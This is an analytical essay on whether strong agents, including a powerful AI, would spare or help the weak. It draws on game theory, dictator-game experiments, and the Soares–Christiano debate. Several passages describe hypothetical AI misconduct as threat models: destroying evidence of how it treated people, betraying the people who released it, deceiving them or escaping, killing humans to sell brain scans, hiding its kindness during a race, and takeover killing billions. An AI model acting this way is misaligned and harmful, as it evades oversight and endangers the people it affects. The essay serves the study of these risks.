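Suppose Bob sees Ann come across an injured stranger who can never repay her. Helping takes 4 units of effort, so it leaves Ann 4 worse off if she doesn't care about strangers. If she does care, the stranger's relief is worth 3 to her, so helping leaves her only 1 worse off. Bob will go into business with her only if she helps.

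- If the business is worth 3 to Ann, she helps only if she cares, so Bob learns what she is like.
- If the business is worth 6, she helps either way. Bob learns nothing from seeing her do it, but he would think badly of her if she refused. The stranger gets help in any case, as long as Bob is willing to take a chance on a partner of average character.

So the weak can benefit from somebody else's search for a partner, even when the helper is only pretending to care.

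But Bob may want to know only how Ann treats people like him. A butcher who kills pigs can get a bank loan as easily as a baker can. European states that took land from the peoples they colonised still signed treaties with each other and lent each other money. Foreign merchants did avoid Portugal after the Inquisition seized property there, but they too had property worth seizing.

Powerful AI systems might pay even less attention to how an agent treats the weak as evidence of its character. PrudentBot cheats a program that always cooperates, but FairBot still cooperates with PrudentBot because it can prove that PrudentBot will cooperate in return. If agents could inspect each other this well, one could destroy the weak without alarming the strong.

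Kindness to the weak affects an agent's reputation only if observers can't see the agent's motives directly and suspect that it might treat them the same way. They have good reason to suspect this if they might become weak themselves.

### Insurance for people who never pay in

Everybody is helpless at some time, as a baby, during an illness or in old age, and so has something to gain from a rule that protects the helpless. Philosophers who think of justice as rules that benefit everyone who follows them have long struggled with whether such a rule would cover people who are helpless all their lives. Such people seem to be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures.

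Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that self-interested people could include them, and offers a game as proof. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable*, explains a later version of it. People meet in random pairs, over and over, with no known last round. Each round goes like this:

1. One member of the pair, the provider, produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other.
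2. If the recipient is active, she can accept the offer or destroy the good, in which case neither gets anything.
3. If the recipient is inactive, for example because she is ill, she can do nothing and gets whatever the provider leaves her.

Most people play all these roles at different times, but some may be inactive for life. The rule that protects the inactive divides people into innocent and guilty. A person becomes guilty by offering an innocent person less than half. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty, and active recipients reject any offer from a guilty provider.

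Sharing can make people better off overall because half a meal is worth more to someone with nothing than to someone who already has the other half. Suppose a whole meal is worth 10 to a person and half is worth 7. A provider who shares gives up 3, and the recipient gains 7. Someone who is in each position equally often averages 7 with sharing, instead of 5 without it.

The rule also gives Ann a reason not to cheat the helpless. Suppose she is the provider in half her rounds, and one in five of the recipients she meets is inactive. While she is innocent, she gets 7 in every round. If she keeps the whole good instead of sharing it with an inactive recipient, she gains 3 at once. From then on she gets something only when she is the provider and the recipient is inactive. That happens in one round out of ten and is worth 10, so she averages 1 per round. Cheating gains her 3 once and loses her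 an average of 6 in every later round, so she shares if her discount factor is at least one third.

Eriksson reports that a person who meets only inactive recipients when she is the provider still benefits from sharing with everyone if she is inactive herself more than 29.29% of the time. The figure makes sense if the whole good is worth 1 and half of it is worth about 0.71. She then loses 0.29 each time she shares half and gains 0.71 each time she is inactive and receives half. If she provides in all the other rounds, her losses and gains balance when she is inactive about 29% of the time. An agent that is never inactive loses 0.29 each time it shares and gets nothing back.

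Eriksson's main objection is that contributors would do better to share with everyone except those who will never contribute. Suppose one in ten of the recipients Ann meets is permanently inactive. If the rule lets providers keep everything when they meet such a recipient, Ann averages roughly 7.2 a round instead of 7. This harsher rule can also be an equilibrium, and in real life people can usually tell who is permanently and severely disabled. Self-interested contributors would have no reason to set up punishments that made them share with such people.

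Some philosophers answer that nearly everyone contributes something. Whether a person is disabled depends partly on how others have built her surroundings, since somebody who can't climb stairs may do well in a town with ramps. Eriksson replies that self-interested people would build the ramps only if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the ramps cost. Another suggestion is that the helpless can give love in return. But then a person's survival would depend on making somebody else feel loved, and that person could mistreat her without fear of losing her. A third is that everyone can at least refrain from breaking the law, but this restraint is worth little to others when it comes from a person who could do no damage anyway.

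Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three complaints: that such a system can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee to, and that it probably won't. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first. Van Schoelandt accepts that no guarantee is available and leaves the third to further research. Vanderschraaf has the opposite worry, that if people can receive the benefits without contributing, the rules might also have to protect embryos and some animals. This suggests that the incentives can support many boundaries on who is protected and don't settle which one people will choose.

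Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, suggests how a society might choose the more generous boundary. His model comes from working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection when one of them fell ill. A worker who refused to contribute lost his good standing, and with it his claim to help, until he contributed again. If the group also helps some members who can never contribute, and counts them as always in good standing, then a worker who refuses to help them loses his own standing, so it is in his interest to contribute.

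A mutual aid scheme can support members who can't contribute only if there aren't too many of them. Suppose there are ten workers, one of them falls ill each week, and all the others who can contribute help the patient. Each contribution takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the patient. A worker who can contribute gives up 0.9 a week on average. If five of the ten can't contribute, she gets back an average of 1.2 a week. If seven can't, she gets back only 0.6 and would do better to leave the scheme.

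Sugden doesn't think the arrangement benefits both sides, because two self-interested people would never agree to help each other if one of them couldn't. He thinks the helpless are included for some other reason. People might stretch the rule "everyone who isn't sick should contribute" into "everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can", or might feel that leaving somebody out would be inhumane. Once the wider rule exists, self-interest is enough to keep each person following it.

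The scheme depends on contributors needing each other and not all switching together to a rule that excludes the permanently helpless. A singleton doesn't need other contributors. It expects never to be helpless, and nobody can reject its offers or destroy what it makes.

### Fear of somebody stronger

Even a singleton on Earth might not be the strongest agent in the universe. It may worry that it will one day meet a more powerful civilisation, which could treat it as it had treated the weak.

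Suppose each civilisation in a long line finds a weaker one and later meets a stronger one. If the stronger party in a meeting exploits the weaker, it gets 3 and the weaker gets nothing. If it spares the weaker, each gets 2. A civilisation in the middle of the line then gets a total of 4 from its two meetings if they all spare, but 3 if they all exploit.

Universal selfishness is an equilibrium, because if the next civilisation will exploit you whatever you have done, you get 2 by sparing the weak and 3 by exploiting them.

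But there is also an equilibrium in which every civilisation spares the weak. Each one follows the rule of sparing a weaker civilisation unless that civilisation exploited one that deserved to be spared. Let *p* be the chance that a civilisation will meet a stronger one that knows what it did and follows the rule. Sparing the weak is then worth 2 + 2*p* and exploiting them is worth 3, so sparing is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. Civilisations also have a reason to enforce the rule, since one that exploits a guilty civilisation gets 3 and stays in good standing.

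Nothing in the game selects the kinder equilibrium. Most of the civilisations would be better off in it, but they can't meet beforehand to agree on it, and one that starts sparing the weak when no others do loses 1. As in the stag hunt, each one's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A civilisation with an 80% chance of meeting a stronger one that knows its record should spare the weak only if it thinks at least 62.5% of such stronger civilisations follow the rule.

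Civilisations that spare everybody wouldn't help to establish the rule. If the next civilisation will spare you whatever you do, you get 5 by exploiting the weak and only 4 by sparing them. The rule needs strong civilisations that are willing to be harsh to those that exploit the weak. It would be easier to establish if many civilisations reasoned alike and knew it, or if they could learn about each other's conduct from a distance before meeting.

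They would also have to agree on who counts as weak. A civilisation that thought the rule covered every animal that can suffer might decide that humans had no claim to mercy because of how they treat pigs.

The chain has the same weakness as a series of swaps with a known last round. A civilisation that is sure it is the strongest has nothing to fear and exploits the one below. If that one can foresee this, it knows good behaviour won't save it, so it exploits too, and so on down the line. For the chain to hold, each civilisation must expect somebody stronger who is also afraid of somebody. Fear may also fade with success. An AI that had explored a large part of the galaxy without meeting anyone would have reason to lower its estimate of *p*, though it could never be certain that nobody was out there.

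The chain protects the weak only while each agent in it thinks there might be a stronger one above it, and while those stronger agents can find out how it treated the weak. An AI that expected to be questioned later might worry less about it if it could destroy the evidence.

### Bargains with agents never met

Some people hope that the strong might keep bargains even with agents they will never meet. Two FairBots could in principle cooperate without exchanging a message if each already knew the other's code. Suppose an AI on Earth wants paperclips, and kind agents with plenty of resources live too far away to ever reach us. They might predict what the AI does and make paperclips in their own region if it spares humans. The AI might predict this and spare us to get the extra paperclips.

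Certain theories of rational choice, often called *logical decision theories*, allow such bargains. Under these theories, an agent should choose as though its decision also determined what accurate predictors of that decision have already concluded. Some people infer that an AI reasoning this way would be considerate to everyone, or would at least leave humans a few stars.

That doesn't follow. Such an agent cooperates when the other side's behaviour depends on its own, because cooperating then gets it more of what it wants. It cheats a program that always cooperates, unless enough of the other agents it expects to deal with would punish it for that. People who released an AI in the hope that it would share the universe with them could be in the same position as that program. Suppose they can't tell whether it would share, so they guess that they have a 50% chance of getting half, and release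 it because a quarter of the universe on average sounds better than nothing. They would have released an AI that was going to betray them for the same reason, so the AI loses nothing by betraying them and gets the whole universe instead of half.

To make a real bargain, people would have to understand the AI well enough to tell whether it would still keep its word once it was far more powerful than them. They would also have to describe what they wanted precisely enough for it to deliver. If they could do both, they could probably build an AI that treated them well without a bargain. The AI might also find it easier to deceive them or escape than to earn its release.

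Humans don't need to understand the AI for it to bargain with distant agents, but those agents have to give it something in return. Suppose sparing humanity would lose the AI 100 paperclips, and a distant benefactor would make 150 in exchange. The AI gains on average only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that this benefactor exists, predicts the AI correctly and makes the paperclips. Other distant agents might be offering paperclips for something else, such as giant gold statues. And a benefactor who cares about people in general could use the same resources to look after people near it, without having to compensate an AI first.

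Some also hope that the AI will suspect it is in a simulation and behave well in case somebody is testing it. But it would need a reason to think the simulators reward kindness to humans rather than, say, skill at making paperclips. It might also be able to tell that it was in the real world, for instance because it had far more computing power than any human test could provide.

People might instead threaten that, if they somehow won, they would run many copies of the AI and make them suffer for its betrayal. An agent that gave in to such threats would attract more of them, so it has a reason to make a policy of ignoring them. People who made the threat only because it might work would then have no reason to carry it out.

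These replies are strongest against the hope of receiving half the universe. A single star system, or the small share of the Sun's light that Earth needs, would take far fewer resources to buy, and it is harder to be confident that nobody anywhere would pay for it. But the AI might find a way to collect the payment while giving up even less. It could scan people's brains, kill them, and keep the scans to sell to any kind aliens it met later.

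All these bargains depend on distant agents who want humans to live, can predict the AI, and will offer it more for sparing us than it would gain by destroying us. Decision theory could at most give the AI a reason to accept such an offer, which would have to come from agents who cared about people who could do nothing for them.

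## Why are people kind to those who can do nothing for them?

People sometimes give things up for others who can do nothing for them. Economists study this with the *dictator game*, in which one person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The stranger has no say, the two never learn each other's names, and they play only once, so a dictator who cared only about money would keep it all.

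*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred of these experiments. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% of them gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave all of it away.

### When dictators can also take

In the standard game, the worst a dictator can do is give the stranger nothing. The strong can usually take from the weak as well, so the game in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) comes closer to the position of Hume's powerless creatures. List gave both members of each pair $5 and the dictator another $5. In the first version, dictators could only give. In the second they could also take $1 of the stranger's money, and in the third up to $5. The fourth had the same $5 limit, but both people had first earned their money by handling mail for half an hour.

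| Version | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could only give | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In the third version the median dictator took $4.50, which left the stranger with 50 cents.

A fixed amount of concern for strangers can't explain these results. A woman who gives $1 because she prefers that to giving nothing should still give it when she could also take $1, since she has already turned down the chance to keep more. List suggests that dictators respond to what seems to be expected of them. When someone in authority hands them money and asks whether they would like to share it, keeping it all looks mean, but it looks decent if they could also have taken the stranger's money.

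But when people had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave the stranger anything nor took anything, and only 28% took, even though nobody could have punished them for it. Being left alone may matter more to the weak than receiving gifts.

Engel reported that the option to take made no significant difference to giving. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014 and found that the option did reduce giving, though the rest of his results held up. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (2026), Abraham and Krčál repeated the comparison with Czech students. The share of dictators who gave something fell from 64% to 42% when they could also take, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. An earlier replication by Cappelen and colleagues found a fall from 74% to 34%.

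The Czech dictators also guessed what the recipients expected from them. They thought recipients expected to gain about 25 tokens when dictators could only give, and to lose about 17 when dictators could also take. In another version, recipients chose whether to enter the game. Dictators who could take were no kinder to recipients who had chosen to enter, and so made themselves vulnerable, than to those entered at random.

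### A little power can be worse than none

Suppose Ann divides 100 tokens between herself and Bob, and neither gets anything if Bob refuses her offer. In this *ultimatum game*, Ann has to offer Bob enough that he accepts. Bob has less power if his refusal destroys only a tenth of each share. If Ann offers him 10 and he refuses, she still gets 81 and he gets 9. If his refusal destroys nothing, he is as powerless as the recipient in a dictator game.

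Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, found that people offered less as recipients grew weaker, but offered more again when recipients had no power at all. If people responded only to incentives, Ann's offers would shrink all the way down the scale. In the researchers' explanation, people treat somebody with a little power as an opponent to bargain with, but feel responsible for somebody who has none. Recipients didn't foresee this. They preferred a little power to none and expected to earn more with it.

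Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy found in their 2015 experiments that people with at least a million euros in the bank were more generous to people on low incomes who had no power than to those who could punish an unfair offer.

In the extortion experiment described earlier, partners could refuse to cooperate, but the double player could then replace them. Handgraaf and colleagues would expect such slight power to bring out hard bargaining. But powerlessness brings out kindness only if the strong also feel responsible. The recipients in these experiments were other people. A caged hen is at least as powerless, but most people who eat her eggs don't seem to feel responsible for her.

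### Feelings that evolved for children

One explanation for this sense of responsibility starts with parental care. Kin selection favours care for one's own young, but animals can't inspect each other's genes, so they respond to cues such as a cry, a round face or an open beak. These cues can mislead them. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick much bigger than itself, and a mother rat will carry another rat's pups back to her nest. The psychologist Stephanie Preston argued in 2013 that human altruism grew out of this kind of care for offspring.

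*Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* notes that many species use valuable resources to help unrelated animals, which fits this account. The account would also explain why people feel more sympathy for a seal pup than for a spider. But it doesn't explain giving in the dictator game well, because the dictator can't see or hear the recipient, who is usually another healthy adult.

Such mistakes also may not last if they do a lot of damage. Some birds that cuckoos exploit have evolved to recognise cuckoo eggs and throw them out.

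### Strangers who might come back

A second explanation is that nobody can be sure an encounter is the last. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, give the example of a traveller who tips at a restaurant abroad she never plans to visit again. The tip looks irrational, but our ancestors lived in small groups and travelled on foot, so somebody they met once was quite likely to turn up again.

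Suppose that when Ann cooperates, she loses 1 and Bob gains 3, and that when Bob cooperates, he loses 1 and she gains 3. If they meet only once, cooperating leaves Ann 1 worse off than defecting. If they meet ten times and Bob plays tit for tat, cooperating earns her 2 a round, or 20 in total. Defecting every time earns her 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, which leaves her 17 worse off. Ann should therefore cooperate if she thinks the chance that they will meet ten times rather than once is more than one in eighteen, or about 5.6%, so she should be nice to Bob even if she is 90% sure that she will never see him again.

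Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, tested this idea with a simulation. Each generation had 500 agents and worked as follows:

1. The program paired the agents at random and made some pairs one-off and others repeated.
2. Each agent saw a cue, a number that tended to be higher in repeated pairs. The cues for the two kinds of pair overlapped, so no agent could be certain which kind it was in.
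3. Each agent used the cue, and its knowledge of how common one-off pairs were, to work out which kind was more likely.
4. It then either played tit for tat or defected in every round.
5. Agents that earned more had more offspring, which inherited their tendencies with occasional mutations.

The key tendency was the probability of cooperating after concluding that the pair would interact only once. It started close to zero and evolved for 10,000 generations.

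In one set of runs, half the pairs met only once, cooperation gave the partner three times what the helper gave up, and agents that judged they were in a one-off pair were wrong 16% of the time. When the other pairs met five times on average, agents evolved to cooperate in 87% of the cases they judged to be one-off. When those pairs met ten times on average, agents cooperated in 96% of such cases. With a clearer cue, which cut the error rate to 7%, cooperation at ten meetings fell to 47%.

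In a second version, agents always defected once they believed a pair was one-off, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed to believe this. They evolved to need a lot of evidence. They cooperated in about 60% of the pairs that were one-off and defected in only about 1% of those that were repeated.

These simulations allowed only two strategies, tit for tat and permanent defection, so an agent that mistakenly defected in the first round could never repair the relationship. In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013) reran the model with agents that could defect first and then start cooperating, and with some partners that retaliated only after two defections in a row. Cooperation in one-off pairs almost disappeared under all 750 combinations of settings.

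The reason follows from the numbers above. If Bob forgives a single defection, Ann can defect once and then cooperate for nine rounds, earning 3 + 18 = 21 instead of the 20 she would earn by cooperating from the start. She does better by testing Bob first, even if she is certain they will meet again. So the generosity in the original simulations depended on partners being unforgiving.

Delton and Krasnow (2014) titled their reply to Zefferman *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*. He did replicate their result for the two original strategies. His simulations also show that uncertainty about the future isn't enough to make agents generous, but they can't establish how forgiving our ancestors were, because he chose the additional strategies himself.

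Even if Delton and colleagues are right, their theory covers only kindness to strangers who could return it if they met again, such as recipients in dictator games. It doesn't cover kindness to a snail on a path, which couldn't return it however often the walker came past.

### Onlookers

People may also give because others are watching and a reputation for generosity can benefit them, as the previous section described. If so, they should give less in private. In the 1990s the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran the dictator game so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, and giving fell by about half.

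In 2006 Jason Dana and colleagues let dictators choose between dividing $10 as usual and leaving with $9, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. About a third of them left. Dictators who cared only about money could have kept the whole $10, and those who cared about the recipient could have kept the same $9 and given away $1. Leaving makes sense for people who don't want to give but also don't want the recipient to think badly of them.

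Some giving remains in private, though. Either those dictators don't quite believe that nobody can find out, or they have another reason to give.

### Norms that people learn

Zefferman's own explanation is that people learn how to behave from those around them. Repeated games have many equilibria, so different groups would have settled into different norms. Someone born into a group usually does best by following its norms, whatever they are, so evolution would have favoured an ability to learn them. Groups with cooperative norms would also tend to outcompete the rest.

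This explanation fits List's results better than the others, because the same people can follow one norm about sharing a windfall and another about leaving alone what a stranger has earned. *Humans expect generosity* also provides direct evidence that people share such norms. In its experiments, people expected dictators to be generous even though the game was played once and nobody could return the favour.

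In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues compared 326 children and 120 adults from six societies, including foragers, herders and city dwellers. In all six, children became less willing to share when it left them with less as they approached middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, and the children came to behave more like the adults around them. This is consistent with children learning a local norm, though they may also be learning what their neighbours will punish.

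Researchers disagree about what makes a society generous. *Social preferences across different populations* describes evidence that people give more in societies where they trade more in markets. But Engel found that in dictator games, people give more in less developed countries, which generally have less market trade.

### Would kindness fade if people knew more?

People can't usually tell whether they will meet a stranger again. The explanations make different predictions about an agent that could.

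| Explanation | What would remove the reason for kindness |
|---|---|
| Feelings that evolved for children | Better recognition of one's own offspring |
| Uncertainty about meeting again | Knowing that an encounter is the last |
| Onlookers | Knowing that nobody will find out |
| Learned norms | A change in the norm, or no longer needing the group |

Only the second explanation directly predicts that kindness would fade in an agent that could reliably tell one-off from repeated dealings. Krasnow and Delton write that somebody who knew for certain that a relationship was one-off should never cooperate. The third explanation makes a similar prediction if the agent could also tell when nobody would hear about what it did.

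How fast kindness faded would depend on whether uncertainty had shaped the agents' beliefs or their motives. The agents in the second version of the simulation cooperated because they found it hard to believe that an encounter was one-off, so they would stop cooperating as soon as they had proof that it was. The agents in the first version cooperated even when they believed an encounter was one-off. They had acquired a generous motive, and better information wouldn't remove it from them. The motive would disappear only over many generations in which generous agents did worse, or if an agent chose to edit its own motives.

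Delton and colleagues found that the clarity of the cue explained only about 1% of the variation in how generous their agents became. But even their clearest cue left room for error, and they didn't test what happens as that error approaches zero, where their theory predicts that generosity would no longer be favoured.

### Does power make people less considerate?

Several well-known studies suggest that people become less considerate when they feel powerful. In one experiment in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2006), researchers led some participants to think about having power, then asked all of them to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had thought about having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. In another experiment, people who felt powerful were worse at recognising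 other people's emotions.

In 2016, a project called Many Labs 3 retested the forehead result and nine other published findings at about 20 universities. It found no reliable effect in the forehead study. This casts doubt on whether spending a few minutes remembering having power changes people much, but it is weaker evidence about people who have held real power for years.

In *Power, distress, and compassion*, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) had people tell each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Listeners who felt more powerful felt less distress and less compassion. But the researchers measured people's existing sense of power and didn't change it, so less compassionate people may be more likely to become powerful, or to feel powerful.

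Power may also bring out motives that people already have. In 2001 Serena Chen and colleagues put some students in a professor's chair and others in a guest's chair, and let them divide a set of tasks between themselves and another person. Among students who tended to think about relationships in terms of what they could get back, those in the professor's chair left more of the work to the other person than those in the guest's chair did, while among students who tended to focus on other people's needs, those in the professor's chair took on more. The study was small and relied on a brief suggestion of power.

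Evidence about wealth, which gives people some power, doesn't show a general decline in kindness either. James Andreoni and colleagues sent wrongly addressed envelopes, some visibly containing cash, to rich and poor households in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of them. The researchers attributed this to the greater financial pressure on poor households, not to the rich being kinder by nature. So an agent with plenty of resources may treat others better simply because it has less need of what it gives up.

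None of these people had absolute power. They still lived among others who could think badly of them, sue them or vote against them.

### How much do people spend on the powerless?

Governments and charities give far more than the few dollars involved in laboratory games. The OECD, which keeps the main record of foreign aid, put aid from its leading donor governments at about $212 billion in 2024, before large cuts the following year. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by Andrew Deutz and colleagues, estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on protecting biodiversity in 2019. Charities for farmed animals have far less, probably a few hundred million dollars a year.

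| Spending | Amount per year | Share of world income |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid from governments (2024) | $212 billion | about 0.19% |
| Conservation (2019) | $124–143 billion | about 0.15% |
| Charities for farmed animals | perhaps $300 million | about 0.0003% |

Not all of this spending is kindness. Governments use aid to win allies, and in 2024 about an eighth of it went on housing refugees inside the donor countries. Conservation protects fisheries and drinking water as well as animals. But the table leaves out private gifts to the poor and the money that farmers and shoppers lose because of animal welfare laws.

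People are much more generous to animals they live with. Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024, which is more than the higher of the two estimates above for worldwide spending on conservation. Pets give their owners company in return, but many owners keep paying vets' bills for an old dog that mostly sleeps.

The harm is on a larger scale. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019. If charities for farmed animals spend $300 million a year, that is less than half a cent per land animal, even if none of the money goes to fish.

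Wild species do better than farmed animals financially, but still not well. In 2019 IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reported that people had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the sixteenth century, and that around a million animal and plant species were at risk. Most of this happened without anybody wanting it, as people cleared land for farms and caught more fish than the sea could replace. Deutz and colleagues estimated that governments spend $274 billion to $542 billion a year on subsidies that damage biodiversity, at least twice what the world spends on protecting it.

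Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2021 that conservation had prevented the extinction of 28 to 48 bird and mammal species since 1993. People saved most of these species without expecting anything useful from them.

People care a little about the powerless, but often not enough to give up something they want. Whether they act on that concern can depend on whether they are making a purchase or voting on a law. Suppose a shopper buys a dozen eggs a week, roughly what two hens lay, and eggs from uncaged hens would add $52 a year to her bill. If keeping one hen out of a cage is worth $10 a year to her, the cage-free eggs are worth only an extra $20, so she buys the cheaper ones. Now suppose she can vote for a law that bans the cages. If it passes, she still pays the extra $52, but the law covers millions of hens. Even if she values each hen's freedom at only a hundredth of a cent a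 year, the total exceeds $52, so she votes for the law.

In 2018 most eggs sold in the United States came from caged hens. That November, about 63% of California voters chose to ban the sale of such eggs in the state.

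## Would minds unlike ours be kind to the weak?

People still keep horses because they like having them around. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks humans could survive a powerful AI in the same way. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he writes that humans would be safe if an AI enjoyed having them around more than whatever it could build from their bodies. But he doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI care in that way.

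The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, agrees that an AI wouldn't share human values automatically. But he doubts it would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms. He and Soares argued about this online in 2023.

### How little would be enough?

Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents to get what they want. His argument has four steps:

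1. Humans would together spend much more than a millionth of their resources on the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist.
2. People could survive on far less than that from an AI. A trillionth of its resources might be enough.
3. Neither evolution nor training would put much pressure on an agent to give up so small an expense.
4. So nobody should be confident that an AI would fall below a trillionth, which is a million times less kindness than humans have.

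The spending figures given earlier support the first step, since even charities for farmed animals receive more than a millionth of world income. But one critic of Christiano points out that people spend far more on eating animals than on helping them, so a small concern for the weak doesn't protect them when it conflicts with a larger interest. Christiano accepts that people kill cows to get something they want. He claims only that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

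Whether a trillionth is enough depends on how much the AI has. Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that owned only the solar system couldn't keep Earth lit with a trillionth of its energy, though that would still be about twenty times as much energy as people use today. If it owned a hundred billion stars like the Sun, a trillionth of their output would be more than 200 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) also expects that a sufficiently advanced AI could keep humans well using a negligible share of its resources, and notes that even selfish humans set aside land for conservation.

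Sparing Earth would set the AI back most at the start, when most of what it could reach would be on Earth. It could instead get material for its first large projects from the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids, where weak gravity makes launching easy. One participant in the discussion estimated that sparing Earth would delay the AI by about a month, and Christiano thought this roughly right.

How much a month's delay matters to the AI depends on its patience. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, it would lose almost 1% of everything it hoped to gain, which is nearly nine billion times a trillionth. The loss would be less than a trillionth only if the AI discounted the future by less than about 12 trillionths a year. In an earlier example, patience gave an AI more reason to clear people off their land, but here it helps them, because a patient AI needs much less kindness to accept the delay.

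The third step assumes that a trillionth of kindness would use too few resources for selection to act against it. In biology, chance outweighs selection when a trait's effect on reproduction is much smaller than one divided by the number of breeding individuals. Whether a mind has that much kindness would then depend on how it happened to form. Christiano thinks a mind with many messy, unrelated preferences is quite likely to have some kindness.

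Suppose an AI has 1,000 minor motives that arose independently, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being a concern for weak agents. The chance that at least one of them is such a concern is about 63%. If the chance for each motive is one in a million, the total is only about 0.1%. Whether having many motives makes concern for the weak likely therefore depends on how rare that concern is, and the two men disagree about how rare it is.

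Competition might also remove even slight kindness if AIs build other AIs over many generations, and the ones that seize the most resources leave the most successors. Losing a trillionth of its resources would still be too little to matter to an AI's success, but a month's delay in a race with other AIs might matter. A patient AI could hide its kindness until the race was over, but everyone it would have been kind to might be dead by then.

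Christiano still put the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, mainly for reasons other than complete indifference to humans. People might die in a war during the takeover, or because several AIs that each cared a little about them failed to agree to spare them. An AI might dislike people, or find that preserving them took more resources than expected. It might also value extra resources less the more it had, in which case Earth could be a large part of what it wanted even if it owned a galaxy.

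### Caring about people in the wrong way

Soares agreed that people could well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in just the right way. But he thought an AI could care about a weak agent's preferences in many other ways, few of which would leave people well off.

An AI might grant people's wishes in a way that left only those who wished very carefully alive and well. It might have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. People's preferences aren't very consistent, so an AI could lead them through a series of changes, each of which they accepted, to a life they would have refused at the start.

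Soares also doubted that humans have the trait Christiano described. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could use the same $5 to help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that if people met a young alien species, they would teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its desires. An AI might similarly be willing to use a few resources on humans but find a related use for them that it preferred. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website where the exchange took place, suggested that an AI that cared about humanlike minds might decide, after thinking about it, to create better ones, because it would have no particular reason to favour those that already existed.

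Christiano replied that most people try something else if the creatures they are trying to help hate the result. He thought some utilitarians might impose a future that the recipients considered as bad as murder, but that most people would ask first. Respecting somebody's preferences usually includes letting them run their own life, which doesn't require a theory of what they would want after endless reflection. Another participant added that a helper who was afraid of doing damage could leave the aliens alone.

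Human behavior gives Soares some support. Canada took Indigenous children from their families and put them in boarding schools that officials described as good for them, and thousands of the children died. People also neuter cats they love. A later commenter on the dispute argued that people learned to care for each other well partly because the people being helped could object and make the helpers change. Humans couldn't correct a far stronger AI this way, so it might go on helping them badly.

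But an owner who neuters a cat usually also feeds it. The exchange moved Soares slightly towards Christiano's view. He said he had become more inclined to think that an AI with the wrong goals would keep existing humans and alter them to suit itself. He thought the argument supported a probability of at least one in 1,000 for this outcome.

Even an AI of good character could leave people with little control. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that encouraging AI systems to behave like virtuous agents can also encourage dispositions that would make very capable systems more autonomous and better able to control humans. The paper warns that people's continued flourishing would then not be entirely up to them, but it doesn't predict that such systems would try to make people worse off.

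### Leaving people alone

Christiano's reply combines two motives that Carlsmith's work helps to separate, and an agent can have either without the other. The first is niceness. In an essay on being "nicer than Clippy" (an AI that wants only paperclips), Carlsmith says that a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. The second motive is respect for *boundaries*, which he also discusses. These mark out what each agent controls, such as its body, home or property.

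| | Respects boundaries | Ignores boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about the weak | Helps them in ways they accept | May remake them for what it thinks is their own good |
| Doesn't care about the weak | Leaves them alone, even if they are starving | Uses their land and bodies for something else |

A utilitarian AI that wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible could be in the top right box. It would care how people felt, but it might replace them with something that produced more pleasure from the same atoms. Carlsmith points out that it would resemble the paperclip maximiser in this respect.

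To show what boundaries add, Carlsmith imagines people who love paperclips. They obey the law, deal honestly and spend their own money on filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal society would tolerate them, as it tolerates stamp collectors. He then imagines that they work so effectively that they come to own most of the world's resources without cheating anyone. They leave everybody else a generous amount of space and turn most distant galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is a very different wrong from killing people and taking what they have.

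So an agent could be a poor choice to run the universe and still be safe to live alongside. Respect for boundaries might be enough for people who mainly want to survive. It also avoids some of the difficulties Soares raises, because an AI can leave a person alone without working out what would make her life go best.

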